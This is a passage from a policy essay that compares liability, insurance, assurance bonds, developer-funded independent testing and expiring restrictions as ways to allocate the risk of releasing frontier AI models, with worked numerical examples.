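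Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. But few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or whether the developer or the user should pay. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for developers and users.

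Lawsuits are even harder when they cross borders. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives patients wrong information, they may have a fairly clear claim against the local company, but the law on the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

The main weakness of strict liability is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If the developer in the example would bear the whole cost of waiting and could pay for all the damage, it would publish the weights only if the chance of danger were below 2%, the same threshold as society's. If it had only $20 billion, its threshold would be 2/22, or about 9%. It would then publish at a 5% chance of danger, because publishing would cost it an expected $1 billion and waiting would cost it an expected $1.9 billion.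 The expected damage to everyone from publishing would be $5 billion.

The Noema article proposes punitive damages, which courts add to ordinary compensation. If courts imposed them after smaller accidents, a developer would pay for some of the risk of catastrophe while it was still solvent. An article in Lawfare instead proposes making frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them cannot pay for. The companies would then have a reason to watch one another, but careful companies would have to pay for damage a careless rival caused.

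Full liability can also make developers too cautious. If customers would get half of the $2 billion benefit, the developer loses only $1 billion by waiting, and its threshold falls to about 1%. According to the abstract of a paper by Mark Geistfeld on LexBlog, strict liability would also make the public pay for a second layer of cover through higher prices, because many victims already have health insurance.

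Dean Ball would move the burden the other way. His plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers that join a private oversight scheme from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. Under a milder version, developers would be presumed not liable unless victims proved otherwise. Both versions encourage developers to accept outside checks but leave victims to bear more of the losses if those checks miss something.

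### Insurance and the losses it cannot cover

Compulsory insurance would make a developer find an insurer before releasing a model. The insurer would charge more for a riskier model, so the developer would pay for some of the risk before any harm occurred. At a 1% chance of a full payout, a $20 billion policy would have to cost at least $200 million. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil prefers compulsory insurance to letting developers choose and pay private verifiers, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025), which comments on California's AI policy, points out that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that owes victims nothing has little to insure.

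Commercial insurers cannot cover the worst losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) estimates that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of coverage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, estimates that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. The company has an interest in selling insurance, but if its estimate is right, the largest policy would pay for only about a fifth of the damage. Existing policies also generally exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure.

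Trout thought that a $20 billion bill might bankrupt several AI startups, though probably not Google or Microsoft. He used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic, but by June 2026 investors had valued it at more than $900 billion. Anthropic could now raise $20 billion much more easily, though $100 billion might still be too much, because a company's value would probably collapse after a catastrophe.

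Insurers may also fail to make their customers safer. Schwarcz and Wolff base this warning on cyber insurance. Insurers relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and mostly set prices by a customer's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount. They did not foresee a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many premiums. Lawyers the insurers provided sometimes kept investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, because the records might help someone sue.

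Trout proposes a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer that the main developers own together. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), which he wrote with Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, argues that such an insurer would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for safety research. The owners would know the technology better than an ordinary insurer does, but they might agree on standards that suit themselves and keep newcomers out.

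Somebody still has to bear the losses above the limit. American law caps liability for a nuclear accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues note in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that the cap does not limit the damage. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists government backstops as another possible remedy. A backstop would compensate victims, but taxpayers would pay for the developer's risk unless the government charged the developer for it.

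### Refundable bonds

A bond makes the developer put up the money first. *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* (Costanza and Perrings) proposed this for activities that might damage the environment. *The 4P Approach to Dealing with Scientific Uncertainty* (Costanza and Cornwell, 1992) describes a system in which a company deposits enough to cover the largest damage that current evidence suggests, and the deposit earns interest. The company gets some of the money back each time it shows that the worst has not happened or will be less severe than thought. If damage occurs, the deposit pays for repairs and possibly for compensation.

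A bond reverses the burden of proof without banning anything. In a lawsuit, doubt about the cause of an injury usually hurts the victim's case. A company that has posted a bond can't get its money back while that doubt remains, so it has a reason to pay for research.

A bond would suit the earlier fishing example quite well. If foreign boats cut the stock to 298 tonnes, the coastal state might lose up to three seasons' catch, or 300 tonnes, while the stock recovered. Fish have a market price, so the two governments could calculate a deposit and return it after good surveys.

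For a frontier model, the worst case is so large that the bond could stop nearly every developer from releasing before the tests are done. Costanza and Cornwell expected the cost to be small, because a company loses only the difference between the interest on the bond and what it could earn elsewhere. But if that difference is 3 percentage points, a $100 billion bond costs $3 billion a year. The developer in the example would rather wait six months for the tests and lose $2 billion. It would do so even if the chance of danger were only 0.5%, below the 2% threshold, because the size of the bond depends on the worst case, not its likelihood.

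If a bond is too small, a company may choose to forfeit it, as some American mining companies did when that was cheaper than restoring the land. Costanza and Cornwell accept that large deposits favor large companies, but argue that the public should not have to pay for damage a business cannot cover. With open weights, there may never be a safe date to return the money, because people can misuse the weights for years.

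### Independent tests at the developer's expense

Developers, who profit from the models, could instead pay for evidence from outside tests without having to prove the models safe. A government could still carry the burden of persuasion.

Keeping the testers independent is difficult. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that auditors who compete for a developer's business may approve whatever it does, as happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Even testers who take no fee may soften their findings to keep access to the next model.

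A regulator could collect the money and assign the testers. Trout cites OpenAI's forecast of $13 billion in revenue for 2025. A 1% levy on that revenue alone would have raised $130 million, more than a year's funding for the government's testing center in the June House draft. Brundage and colleagues list levies and payment by insurers among the alternatives, but they do not recommend one because there is so little evidence on how well these work.

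Money also cannot produce experienced testers quickly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. A test result leads to compensation or stops a release only if another rule gives it that effect.

### Restrictions that lapse without evidence

A government that fears immediate harm can act first and give itself a deadline to produce evidence. An American federal judge, for example, can issue a restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless there is good cause to extend it.

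The June order applied "until further notice". Officials could still have acted within hours if the order had been set to expire after 14 days unless the Commerce Department showed its evidence to a judge or outside experts. But they, not Anthropic, would have had to justify a longer shutdown. An expiry date like this would suit access decisions especially well, because whoever shut people out would have to give reasons or let them back in.

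The weakness is that missing evidence does not make a model safe. If 100 models each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 70% of the dangerous ones with no false alarms, then on average it catches seven and passes 93, of which three are dangerous. A model that passes therefore has about a 3% chance of being dangerous. In the illustrative example, that is far below the 29% threshold for the hosted service but above the 2% threshold for the weights. If another six months of study would show whether the model is dangerous, the restriction on the weights should not lapse yet.

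Developers and officials could also abuse the deadline. As with review deadlines, a developer could stall unless the time limit began only once the testers had what they needed. Officials might issue a new order the day the old one lapsed, which a law could prevent by requiring new evidence for each renewal.
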